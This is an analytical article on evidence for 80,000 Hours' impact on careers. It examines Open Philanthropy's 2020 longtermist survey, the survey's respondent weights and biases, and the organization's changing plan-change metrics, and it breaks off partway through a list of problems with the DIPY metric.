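# Evidence on 80,000 Hours' impact: Open Philanthropy's 2020 longtermist career survey

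## 80,000 Hours, its main funder and the people surveyed in 2020

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill started it in 2011, when they were about to leave Oxford, after a lecture they gave led several people in the audience to change their career plans. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organization publishes career guides on its website, produces a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. As of early 2026, it said it had reached more than 10 million readers and advised over 7,500 people. It now focuses on the dangers of advanced AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). In 2020 it covered a wider range of problems, though AI was already at the top of its list.

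The organization considers itself part of effective altruism (EA), a movement and set of ideas aimed at using money and careers to do as much good as possible. It also accepts longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of all future generations is among the most important moral priorities. Longtermists often work on threats that could kill or permanently cripple humanity, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control.

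80,000 Hours' biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give away over $4 billion.

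In 2020, Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, surveyed 217 people who were doing or considering longtermist work and asked what had increased their positive impact on the world. 80,000 Hours ranked among the most influential of the 34 organizations, written works and meeting places listed. This is fairly direct evidence that 80,000 Hours influenced these people, but weaker evidence that they would have done something else without it. Open Philanthropy could only guess whether their careers then did good.

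### Why career advice is hard to evaluate

Career advice is slow to show results. Someone who reads a guide at 20 may take a relevant job at 25, and the job may produce nothing of value for years after that. Most of the evidence is self-reported, and people have to imagine what they would have done if they had never found a particular website. Advisers can't see much of how their advice changes careers either. In 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), staff attributed the career changes they had found to a mixture of online research, coaching, events and contact with the community, but were unsure which had mattered most.

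Then several groups can claim the same person. The usual yardstick is counterfactual impact: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. Suppose a student moves from consulting into biosecurity, and call the value of that move 100. She first heard of the field at a university EA group, an 80,000 Hours adviser persuaded her to try it, and a foundation paid for her master's degree. Suppose also that all three were necessary, so that without any one of them she stays in consulting. The university group's counterfactual impact is then 100 − 0 = 100. The same subtraction gives 100 for 80,000 Hours and 100 for the foundation. Each can truthfully report the whole move as its own effect, and the reports add up to 300% of one career change. (The student was necessary too, which makes 400%.)

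*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that each of these figures is correct but that they shouldn't be added together. Removing all three groups at once is a different comparison, in which the world loses 100. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers to split the credit using a formula from game theory. A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the groups could have joined. Three groups can join in six orders. Only the last to join completes the student's move, and each group is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6 of 100, or about 33. If either of two groups would have been enough alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, which seems unfair to both, but a Shapley value of 50.

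The accounting matters once costs are included. If each of the three groups spent 40 on the student, in the same units as the impact, each can show a return of 2.5 to one, but together they spent 120 to get 100. A commenter made this point with similar numbers under *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), another Forum post. A donor who funds one group, while the others carry on regardless, should use that group's own counterfactual impact, but a donor big enough to fund all of them should look at the total. Open Philanthropy is much closer to the second kind of donor, since it also funded other organizations on the survey's list.

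A reply from 80,000 Hours under the same post played the problem down, saying that its staff rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. They usually assumed that the person would have made the same move anyway, between six months and four years later. On that model, 80,000 Hours gets credit for at most four years of the student's biosecurity work, out of perhaps forty. This limits the total credit if the guesses about timing are roughly right, but nobody can observe when the person would otherwise have made the move.

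Funders also have to separate average from marginal impact. Average impact is everything an organization achieved divided by everything it spent. Marginal impact is what the next dollar or employee would add. Suppose an organization brings about 100 career changes on $1 million, and 110 once its budget rises to $1.5 million. Its average is then about 73 changes per $1 million, but the extra $500,000 brought about only 10 more, a rate of 20 per $1 million.

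Something like this may have happened at 80,000 Hours. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, judged that the organisation had produced fewer career changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Todd's leading guess was that its rapidly growing reach between 2015 and 2017 had opened up a new audience and given a one-off boost to career changes. A survey of people looking back on their careers mostly gives evidence about average impact, but the size of the next grant depends on what additional money would achieve.

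### How Open Philanthropy chose its respondents

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the survey between September and November 2020. Zabel led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on building the EA community, and Rose was a program associate there. They wanted to know which efforts had drawn people into longtermist work and helped them do more good, so that Open Philanthropy could make better-informed grants. Rose published the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), a series of seven posts.

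Only people with an invitation could take part. A much broader EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities ran the same year, had about ten times as many respondents and took about 20 minutes. Rose and Zabel told their invitees to expect two hours, and Rose later guessed that three was more typical. They were looking for people who met four criteria:

1. The person did longtermist priority work or was interested in doing it. The term covers whatever Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff ranked high, mainly risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and growing the EA community.
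2. Open Philanthropy or its advisers thought that the person's career had high expected value, meaning a lot of good on average across the ways it might turn out.
3. That opinion was recent: it had formed, or risen a lot, since mid-2017.
4. The person knew EA ideas, or someone in the community, well enough not to find such detailed questions strange.

A small number of people got in without meeting all four.

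The names came largely from advisers, whom Rose and Zabel picked because they knew many people in their field and seemed to be decent judges of them. These fields included technical AI safety, applied AI, biosecurity, emerging technologies and community-building. The rough bar for the second criterion was that an adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the nominee. The adviser should also be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to prevent the nominee from being magically barred from the field. Rose expected advisers to interpret this bar quite differently. Zabel then revised the list, using her own judgement and the opinions of colleagues and a few other advisers.

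Open Philanthropy sent 242 invitations, where possible through someone the invitee knew, and offered respondents $200 to keep or give to a charity. About 90% (217 people) answered, so the 25 who didn't can't have distorted the results much. Rose checked the missing names and saw no strong pattern, though people on the fringes of Open Philanthropy's social network may have been somewhat less likely to reply. Any serious bias in the sample would have come from the choice of whom to invite.

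Rose sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term. Besides the three main areas, the categories included government policy more broadly, research on global priorities, and other big-picture research on humanity's future. About 15% had a clear interest in two or more areas, and Rose used judgement to assign them to a category. The "unsure" category was large, partly because many respondents were young.

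They were also unusually academic, with 61% having studied at one of the world's top 15 universities (on a list Rose compiled from two rankings) and 39% holding or working on a doctorate. They reported much deeper involvement in EA than respondents to the general EA Survey. 80,000 Hours aims its one-to-one advice at unusually ambitious and high-performing people, and the sample overlaps heavily with that audience. The standing of 80,000 Hours among these 217 people therefore can't be generalised to all its readers.

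### The respondent weights

Even within this group, Open Philanthropy thought some careers would turn out far more valuable than others. So it gave each respondent a weight, a number for the guessed altruistic value of their career from a longtermist point of view.

Rose and Zabel first took basic résumé details and career plans from the survey answers, and collected advisers' comments on respondents the advisers knew. One adviser then gave each of the 217 respondents a provisional weight, mostly using general expectations because many of the names were unfamiliar. Other advisers entered their own figures where they disagreed, and anyone could revise a figure after discussion or defer to someone who knew the person better. Finally, Rose and Zabel put the advisers' figures on a common scale and averaged them for each respondent.

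Many of these advisers came from Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of staff and trusted outsiders that regularly set the size of grants to several of Open Philanthropy's largest EA grantees. That work gave its members useful knowledge of the field. But the weights and the grants also reflected some of the same people's opinions, so a weighted result that agrees with a past grant decision is not fully independent confirmation of it.

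A respondent's weight is proportional to the expected value they represent, so if one respondent of weight 200 credits 80,000 Hours, that counts as much as ten respondents of weight 20 doing so. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of people could shift a weighted result. Six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it all received the same weight, to spare colleagues from ranking each other.

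Rose said that the numbers were rough and that some individuals would get meaningfully different weights if the team repeated the exercise. The weights are also known to favor people who had been in the field longer, because they had had more time to do something impressive and because advisers tended to give newcomers they knew little about more ordinary scores.

Because the low weights were often the least certain, Rose reran the analysis without respondents weighted 25 or below, roughly the bottom 30%. The main results changed little. This is only mildly reassuring for the weighted results, because the dropped respondents held much less than 30% of the total weight, so removing them could hardly have changed a weighted total. Errors in the few very large weights would affect the results more, and this check doesn't test for them.

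### Who is missing, and who did the choosing

The sample consists mostly of success stories. If 80,000 Hours talked to 100 people who were leaning toward AI safety, helped 20 of them and put 10 off the field for good, the respondents could include the 20 but almost certainly not the 10. Rose acknowledges this and expects to learn less from the data about whom these organizations put off, though still something, since people who were only partly put off might be in the pool. Filling that gap would take a sample of people who met 80,000 Hours and went elsewhere, because reanalyzing the 217 answers can't fill it.

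Timing is another limitation. Rose and Zabel set the mid-2017 criterion to capture recent influence, but it only partly worked. Respondents had first heard of EA ideas in 2015 on average, and Rose concluded that people often need two to four years after first hearing of the ideas to become involved enough to get an adviser's attention. Rose thinks, without having clean data, that most of the recorded influence dates from 2015 to 2018, and warns readers to be careful with organizations that were most active outside those years. The window probably favors 80,000 Hours, because it includes 2017, which Todd singled out as unusually good, and the years of fast growth just before it.

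Some of the advisers who nominated respondents worked at organizations on the survey's list. Even an adviser acting in good faith knows people from their own workplace or its programs best, and those people are the most likely to credit that organization. Rose names this as a potential source of bias but does not estimate its size. Drawing advisers from several fields and having Zabel revise the list should have reduced the influence of any one adviser. These steps would do less to correct a preference most advisers shared, such as one for people already well connected in EA.

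Leaders of several organizations on the list, including 80,000 Hours, also commented on the survey's design. This seems a smaller concern, because feedback on a draft can change how a question is worded or what the list includes, but it gives an organization much less influence over the results than choosing who answers. Rose and Zabel designed the survey themselves, and Bastian Stern, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, vetted the data and the analysis. Still, all of these people worked for the funder or for an organization with a stake in the answers.

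Rose has a better defence of the small sample. She argues that promising newcomers to longtermist work were so rare in 2020 that 217 of them were a substantial fraction of the total. This lessens the concern about chance variation, but only for people whom Open Philanthropy and its advisers already knew and rated highly. Rose expected to have missed many others doing valuable work.

Open Philanthropy also let 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, use the questionnaire for their own impact evaluations, and helped survey some people whom the two organizations wanted to know more about. Rose left those answers out of the report because the respondents did not necessarily meet the selection criteria. Including them would probably have made 80,000 Hours look more influential, because it had helped choose this group in order to study its own effects.

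## How the survey's answers were scored and where 80,000 Hours came out

Rose and Zabel asked respondents in four ways what had helped them do more good. Respondents first answered in their own words, and only later saw the survey's list of 34 influences. Each set of answers gave a separate ranking. 80,000 Hours ranked well both before and after respondents saw the list, though its exact place varied.

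### Answers in respondents' own words

Respondents first briefly described how they had come to longtermist work, then brainstormed about what had raised their expected impact above that of their peers. Peers were people with similar abilities and a similar start in life, such as siblings or classmates, so going to university didn't count if most of them had gone too. Separate questions covered the teenage years, life after 19, people who had influenced them, and anything else. The instructions encouraged respondents to consider influences well beyond EA.

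Open Philanthropy's simplest measure, free-text mentions, was the percentage of respondents who brought something up at all in these answers. Rose read every response and tagged the people, organizations, works and meeting places in it. A podcast that someone vaguely remembered enjoying counts as much as one that made them change jobs, so the measure shows how many people something affected but not how much. In the weighted version, each person counts in proportion to their respondent weight.

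Respondents then picked the four factors from their own brainstorm that had increased their impact most. A factor's score is its share of all 867 resulting listings, which included answers like "my mom" and "inherent altruism", so even the highest-scoring influences got a small percentage. About 38% of the listings named a specific person or one of the 34 influences. Another 11% were clearly about EA but too general to assign, such as "conversations with EAs".

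Sorting these answers took some judgment. When someone listed 80,000 Hours' coaching, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to the organization and half to the person who had been their coach. This makes sense for comparing people with organizations. But the coach was doing the job 80,000 Hours had hired them for, so anyone who wants to know what the coaching program achieved should put the two halves back together. On this point the score for 80,000 Hours is probably too low. (The rule may not have been universal, because an example in the same write-up counts "80k Coaching" as a full listing.)

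Neither measure shows what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy told respondents not to worry, while brainstorming, about whether something else would have had the same effect. It asked about that later but did not adjust the scores for the answers. A respondent who would have discovered AI safety through a friend a month later could still list 80,000 Hours among their top four.

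### Ratings of the 34 influences

Respondents then filled in a table saying how each of the 34 influences had affected them. Open Philanthropy scored "slightly helped" as 1 impact point, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10. The matching options for hindering scored −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme options at most three times. They could also tick several options for the same influence, and Open Philanthropy then took the average. For example, someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point.

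An influence's weighted share of the impact points is then:

Σᵣ (wᵣ × sᵣᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ Σᵣ (wᵣ × sᵣⱼ)

Here wᵣ is the weight of respondent r, and sᵣᵢ is that respondent's score for influence i. The top line adds up the weighted scores for one influence. The bottom line adds up the weighted scores for every influence j, including any that respondents wrote in. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the unweighted share.

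A "slightly helped" from a respondent of weight 100 adds 100 × 1 = 100 weighted points, the same as a "helped a lot" from a respondent of weight 10 (10 × 10 = 100). Open Philanthropy wanted this because a small improvement to a very valuable career may do as much good as a large improvement to an ordinary one. But it also means an error in someone's weight matters as much as an error in their rating.

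The 1-3-10 scale is also a judgment call, as Open Philanthropy acknowledges. Suppose 30 people said one influence "helped" and nine said another "helped a lot", with everyone weighted equally. Both influences would score 90 points. If the three steps were worth 1, 2 and 3, the first would score 60 and the second 27. If they were worth 1, 10 and 100, the first would score 300 and the second 900. The formula also doesn't correct for how generous respondents are with their ratings. Someone who ticks "helped" for 20 influences gives 60 points in total, while someone who ticks it for five gives 15.

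No influence got more than 10% of the impact points. An even split among the 34 influences would have given each about 3%, so the leaders were above average, but not by a huge factor. The highest-scoring influences got around 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as impactful as the rest, and the results shifted them toward thinking that impact was more evenly spread. Negative ratings were rare and hardly affected the totals.

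Finally, respondents named up to three influences from the table that had helped them most. Like the top-four question, this measure, called "top influences", ignores moderate benefits. Write-ins made up only 6% of the answers.

### The place of 80,000 Hours

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose gave an unranked list of seven influences that had done well across several measures: 80,000 Hours; the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the main EA conferences; local and university EA groups; the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford; and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. OpenAI, the Center for Applied Rationality and the discussion site LessWrong formed a second tier, which did as well on some measures but worse on others.

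While fundraising in December 2023, 80,000 Hours reported where it placed in the weighted rankings. Its placements are consistent with what Open Philanthropy had written about local EA groups, which tied with 80,000 Hours for first on one unprompted measure and were alone in first on the other.

| Weighted ranking | Free-text mentions | Top four factors | After seeing the list |
|---|---|---|---|
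| 80,000 Hours | Tied for 1st | 4th | 2nd on the ratings |
| Local EA groups | Tied for 1st | 1st | 4th or 7th |
| Open Philanthropy | 13th or 15th | 13th or 15th | 1st or 2nd |

Open Philanthropy's own result is the clearest reason to be cautious about prompted answers. Hardly anyone seems to have thought of it unprompted as a major influence on their life, but it ranked at the top when respondents were shown its name. Open Philanthropy suggests mostly ignoring this result. Respondents may have been giving it credit for funding other items on the list, and they knew that it was running the survey and could see who had written what. If the 80,000 Hours ranking above includes Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy must have come first on the ratings, and 80,000 Hours would be first without it.

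Rose also checked 50 respondents' answers closely for consistency. For example, someone who listed a university group but not Bostrom's books among the four biggest influences on their life would be inconsistent if they then chose the books over the group from a shorter list. About 20% of the 50 were inconsistent in this way.

One explanation is that people who see an organization's name answer an easier question instead, such as whether they like it. But a list can also remind them of a real influence they had forgotten. Rose was more suspicious of prompted answers by default, but couldn't say which kind was more accurate overall and recommended giving all four measures about equal weight. Even the unprompted answers weren't entirely free of suggestion, because respondents knew the survey was about EA.

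80,000 Hours did fairly well in this comparison. Its reputation may have improved its ratings, but the list can't explain its tie for first place in free-text mentions, because respondents wrote those before seeing the list. The evidence that it had a very large effect on individual people is a bit weaker, since it dropped to fourth when respondents had to choose only four factors.

### Weights, chance and cost

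The weights mattered a lot for OpenAI, which did very well on the weighted prompted measures and substantially worse on the unweighted ones. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact.

Suppose two OpenAI employees with a weight of 300 each say that the company helped them a lot, and 20 people with a weight of 50 each say that 80,000 Hours helped them. 80,000 Hours leads by 60 points to 20 before weighting, but OpenAI leads by 6,000 to 3,000 after it. The weighting may also be partly circular, because the advisers who set the weights had basic résumé details. A job at OpenAI could raise a respondent's weight, which then multiplied the credit the respondent gave to OpenAI. This should be less of a problem for 80,000 Hours, which mostly tries to help people it doesn't employ.

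Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of respondents, for which a standard approximation is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Open Philanthropy keeps the real weights confidential, but if 207 people had a weight of 50 and ten had a weight of 500, the 217 respondents would give about as much precision as 78 equally weighted ones.

Some of the differences between influences could easily be due to chance. Rose reported no significance tests because no question had more than 217 answers. Such tests estimate how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if there were no real difference. A commenter replied that the data were stronger than this suggests, because each person had rated many influences. Ten ratings each from 200 people would make 2,000 data points. An analyst could also subtract each person's rating of one influence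 from their rating of another, which would remove the effect of some people rating more generously than others.

The commenter seems right about the ratings, but the method would help much less with the top-four question, where few people listed any given organization. In the unweighted ranking, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Future of Humanity Institute were each listed by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, yet they ranked third, fourth and fifth. If 15 people listed one organization and ten others listed another, the gap could easily be chance, since 25 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. The difference between, say, second and fourth place on this measure therefore means little.

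Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure. It worried that a public ranking would give people a worse impression of low-scoring organizations than the evidence justified, and it offered to discuss sharing more with people who needed it for their work. Without the full results, outsiders can't redo the analysis with a different scale or without the largest weights.

The tiers also don't account for size or cost. 80,000 Hours needs staff and a yearly budget to keep advising people, while Singer's best-known books had been in print for decades. The two share a tier, but that doesn't show which produced more per dollar. A small group that helped three people with a few thousand dollars could be a better use of money than anything in the top ten without appearing there.

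### What other surveys found

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* put a similar question to a much wider group. Respondents chose up to three factors that had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact. Personal contacts came first, on 38.7%, just ahead of the 80,000 Hours website on 37.1%. GiveWell had 32.1%, EA groups 25.6% and the 80,000 Hours podcast 20.6%. Some people will have picked both the website and the podcast, so adding those two figures would overstate the organization's reach.

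Like Open Philanthropy's ratings, these were prompted answers from people already involved in EA. But Open Philanthropy hadn't picked these respondents, so it is harder to attribute 80,000 Hours' standing to one funder's social network. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to choose 80,000 Hours' website and one-to-one advice. GiveWell, which is in neither of Open Philanthropy's tiers, was more popular with less engaged respondents.

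The EA Survey also found more dissatisfaction. When asked what had negatively affected their involvement in EA, 9.6% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours. Only personal contacts were chosen more often (13.2%). Rethink Priorities thinks this is partly because so many people had come across both. The positive figures come from a question about impact rather than involvement, so subtracting the 9.6% from them wouldn't give a net effect. Still, the result suggests that negative ratings were rare in Open Philanthropy's survey partly because of who was in it.

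In Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey, 50.7% of respondents cited 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in EA. In the 2022 edition the figure was 58%, the highest for any factor, according to 80,000 Hours. Results like these depend heavily on who answers. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users, 61% considered it the most influential EA resource for their careers.

The closest check on the 2020 results is a repeat survey that the same funder ran in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's grants for bringing people into the field, describes the results. The survey covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents again listed, without prompting, the four influences most important to their careers. Of the 329, 82 (25%) named university groups, 66 (20%) named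 80,000 Hours, 38 (12%) named CEA's conferences and 37 (11%) named Yudkowsky's writing. University groups are many separate clubs, so 80,000 Hours was the single organization named most often.

The 2023 percentages are shares of people, while the 2020 scores for top factors are shares of listings, so comparing them doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours had become more or less influential. Open Philanthropy made that comparison privately and, according to 80,000 Hours, said that the organization had influenced a similar proportion of respondents in 2020–2022 and probably a larger number of people. Most of the influence recorded in the first survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so the later result makes it less likely that the first survey only reflected an unusually good period for 80,000 Hours.

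The repeat has some of the same weaknesses as the original. Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of work themselves. She also warns that respondents may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because they knew who was asking. The results are also several years old, and Bergal thinks more people have since come to AI safety directly instead of through EA.

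Bergal separately collected some career histories, which she says she partly cherry-picked. One is from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had expected to go into finance. In his second year at university, a call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers and should just gather information. The adviser also connected him with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't had the initiative to contact. He also credits a Harry Potter fan fiction he read at 14, a summer program and the EA group at Cambridge, where a friend might eventually have given him the same push.

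## How 80,000 Hours counts the careers it has changed

Since 2013, 80,000 Hours has been trying to count career changes like Nanda's, which people attribute at least partly to the organization. It calls these plan changes. Staff have replaced the unit of measurement several times because earlier versions gave too much weight to small changes or too much credit to 80,000 Hours for large ones.

### The first counts

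In its 2014 evaluation, 80,000 Hours counted 107 significant plan changes up to December 2013. To qualify, someone had to say that their chance of pursuing some mission, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20 percentage points. They also had to attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours, and staff had to find a plausible explanation of how it happened. A reader whose chance of choosing medical school rose from 55% to 75% would just have met the threshold. The count therefore measured intentions, and some of these people may not have done anything differently yet.

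Staff found 58 of the 107 cases through a survey, 20 through an evaluation of their coaching and 19 through a blog post, and already knew about the other ten. They wrote up ten randomly chosen cases and asked those people to check the accounts. But about a quarter of the 107 people knew the staff personally, and 80,000 Hours thought it was more likely to be overstating its influence than understating it. The 39 people who planned to earn money to give away expected to donate over £2.5 million in three years, but attributed only £700,000 of this (28%) to 80,000 Hours.

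By 2015 the organization had dropped the 20% rule. *New definition of a significant plan change* explained that a 20% shift was hard to measure, and that going from 80% to 100% sure of an existing plan technically counted, though staff had never included such cases. Under the new definition, people had to report that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Moving from maths to economics within academia counted, as did giving away an extra 10% of one's income in the same job. Deciding that a different problem was more pressing, without acting on it, didn't count.

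This was easier to apply, but it relied on people's own accounts of what had caused the change and whether it was an improvement. 80,000 Hours planned to examine those questions separately every year or two. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* reports a total of 453 by the end of 2015, with 353 recorded that year. Staff date a change by when they find out about it, so extra surveying can make a year look better than it was.

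### Impact-adjusted plan changes

In October 2015, staff began to score each change 0.1, 1 or 10, according to how much additional good they expected it to do. The sum of the scores, called the impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC), became the organization's main metric. Open Philanthropy (2017) also used it for forecasts when it made a grant.

80,000 Hours scored career changes in points. One point was supposed to equal one extra Giving What We Can pledge (a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities) by someone likely to give about as much as the median member. A typical 10-point change was someone going to work at an organization like GiveWell, or starting to give over $100,000 a year, largely because of 80,000 Hours. A 0.1-point change might be someone taking a job to build useful skills without clearly focusing on a pressing problem. For the most valuable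 cases, staff interviewed the person and usually asked people who knew the field for their own estimates.

The scores give a different picture of growth than the number of career changes alone. In 2016, staff recorded 1,465 changes, about six times as many as the year before, but more than half scored only 0.1. In 2017, the total fell slightly, while the number of new changes scored 10 rose from 19 to 50.

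The value of the unit itself was less clear. Giving What We Can estimated that each pledge led to about $60,000 in extra donations, while 80,000 Hours valued the average change rated 1 at $7,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only about a quarter of the changes rated 1 were pledges, and the $7,000 is in "donor dollars", the amount that 80,000 Hours' donors would have to give to their next-best option to do as much good. Still, the $7,000 estimate came from a random sample of ten cases, which is a small sample for valuing 1,500 changes.

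### How a few cases drove the 2017 total

During 2017, staff concluded that some changes rated 10 were worth at least 100 times as much as a change rated 1, so they added ratings of 100 and 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reported roughly 2,400 IASPCs for the year, double the 2016 figure, and mentioned ten changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000. Adding those to the year's smaller changes gives about 3,200, which doesn't match the reported total.

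This is because the ten came from the organization's whole history. The yearly table has only three changes rated 100 in 2017. When staff upgraded an old case, they added only the difference, so someone whose rating rose from 10 to 100 contributed 90 new points.

| Rating | Changes recorded in 2017 | Points from a simple sum | Points if upgrades add only the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 728 | 73 | 73 |
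| 1 | 632 | 632 | 632 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total | 1,414 | 2,505 | 2,375 |

The last column assumes that the three cases rated 100 had previously been 10s, and that the case rated 1,000 had been a 100. The same assumption fits the corrected 2017 figures in the appendix to the next review by 80,000 Hours, which have two changes rated 100 and leave out the 0.1s. It gives 2,212 points there, and the published total was 2,211. (Staff don't seem to have subtracted the old points of people who went from 1 to 10, but doing so would lower the 2017 total by only about 35.)

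So one person probably accounted for around 38% of the year's points. The dollar estimates were similarly concentrated. 80,000 Hours valued all the changes it had ever recorded at $55.8 million in donor dollars, including $20 million for the top case and $15.2 million for the next nine. Its estimates for the top case ranged from $700,000 to $60 million, and staff thought that a year earlier they would have valued it at about $3 million. By one of their estimates, the ratio of value to cost rose from 5.2 to 9.3 during 2017, but it stayed flat when this case was excluded.

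Some careers may well do far more good than others, so a lopsided total could be accurate, but a few changes can then determine how one year compares with the next. In 2018 the total fell by 23%, mostly because no new change was rated 1,000, as one had been in 2017. Excluding that change, the total would have risen by 28%. The number of new changes rated 100 rose from two to ten, though 80,000 Hours thought these mainly reflected work from earlier years. Counting practices also changed. Staff removed several survey appeals from the website, and the number of people who filled in an impact survey dropped from 6,680 to 3,909. Staff also seem to have become stricter about giving a rating of 10, which they thought had lowered the number of 10s by about 20%.

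That year staff also started formally recording cases where they had made someone's career less valuable. They found five and thought there were probably more. As in Open Philanthropy's survey, people put off by the advice were the least likely to be found.

Another weakness of the dollar values was that they drew heavily on a 2017 survey in which about 30 EA leaders said how much money their organizations would accept in exchange for losing a recent hire. 80,000 Hours later wrote in *Our mistakes* that it should have been more skeptical of the answers. For instance, it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits could take up.

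In a comment on 80,000 Hours' EA Forum summary of the 2017 review, a reader argued that if an EA organization would otherwise have hired someone else, the impact is only the difference between the two candidates. Todd replied that these organizations were short of talent, and cited the same survey as evidence that they valued an extra hire highly even after allowing for replacements. The reader had the impression that they usually had several good candidates to choose from. Todd's reply looks weaker now than it did then, because 80,000 Hours later told people to rely less on the survey's figures.

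### Why 80,000 Hours dropped the IASPC

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organization's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

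Staff then rechecked their own cases, and five changes rated 100 or more failed the new standard. There had been only 21 such changes by the end of 2018. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It concluded that it had believed too readily that it had caused trajectory changes, meaning changes to a career's long-term direction that wouldn't have happened otherwise. It had been especially wrong about people with existing ties to EA, because the community often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours.

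Speed-ups, where someone would have made the same move later, were also a problem. Staff had counted the benefit of an earlier start but hadn't properly counted what the person would have learned in the meantime. Someone who leaves consulting for biosecurity two years early gains two years in the field but arrives with two fewer years of consulting experience. The ratings were also sometimes inconsistent, many donors hadn't found the metric useful, and it often hadn't helped staff set priorities.

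### DIPYs and criteria-based plan changes

During 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one year of full-time work building two replacements. For "top plan changes", staff study in depth the cases they think account for most of the expected value. They ask about other influences and no longer accept someone's word that 80,000 Hours changed the course of their career.

80,000 Hours values these cases in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). Staff start with a year of work at the peak of someone's career, adjust it for how much good they expect the work to do, and discount it more the further in the future it falls. As a simplified example, two peak years in a role judged three times as valuable as the standard one, discounted by half, would come to 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 DIPYs. The impact adjustment is probably the least reliable part, because people's views on the importance of different problems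 can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the risks from AI are exaggerated might value an AI safety job at close to zero.

The other replacement is the criteria-based plan change (CBPC). A case counts if the person has taken a different job or graduate course, and there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. This is quicker to rate than the IASPC and should leave less room for raters to disagree. Unlike the 2014 and 2015 definitions, it also requires people to have acted. But it treats a minor job move the same as one that might shape a whole field, and staff weren't sure how well the number of CBPCs tracked the number of top plan changes.

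In the 2020 review, Todd reported 188 CBPCs and a net 11 new top plan changes, as staff had added 12 and removed one that no longer met the criteria. Todd also cut the previous year's estimate of plan changes per full-time worker for 2018–2019 by 20% and raised the estimate for 2016–2017. These revisions show how long it can take to learn how well a given year went.

### The 2022 user survey

80,000 Hours applied the CBPC test again in a 2022 survey of its users, in which 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. It found that 266 of them, about a quarter, met the test. Staff picked out 19 cases (about 2% of the 1,021) as the most impressive and another 69 as moderately impressive.

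The 30% threshold also means that 80,000 Hours caused only some of the 266 changes. If each change had exactly a 30% chance of depending on the organization, it would have caused about 80 of them. The real figure should be higher, since 30% is the minimum.

The choice of people to ask helps explain why 61% of respondents to this survey considered 80,000 Hours their most influential EA resource, while only 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours had promoted the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and across its website. It also emailed everyone it had advised, people it had previously rated as plan changes, and people who had told it that it helped them get a job. Team leads even wrote personally to people whom their programs had affected. (It did also contact rejected applicants, and advertised on Reddit and in EA Facebook groups.)

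Contacting the people most likely to have changed their plans is a sensible way to find plan changes, but it makes the percentages nearly useless as estimates for anyone else. The survey was more helpful for comparing 80,000 Hours' own products. Over a quarter of the people with CBPCs who had found the organization in 2021 or 2022 mentioned its 2017 career guide, which staff had stopped promoting in 2019. 80,000 Hours released a new edition in 2023.

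### What 80,000 Hours uses instead of a single number

When a reader asked in 2023 how the metrics fitted together, Brenton Mayer, who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022, answered that none of them was strong enough to rely on the way a company relies on revenue. The DIPY came closest, but Mayer listed seven problems with it:

1. It lags by years.
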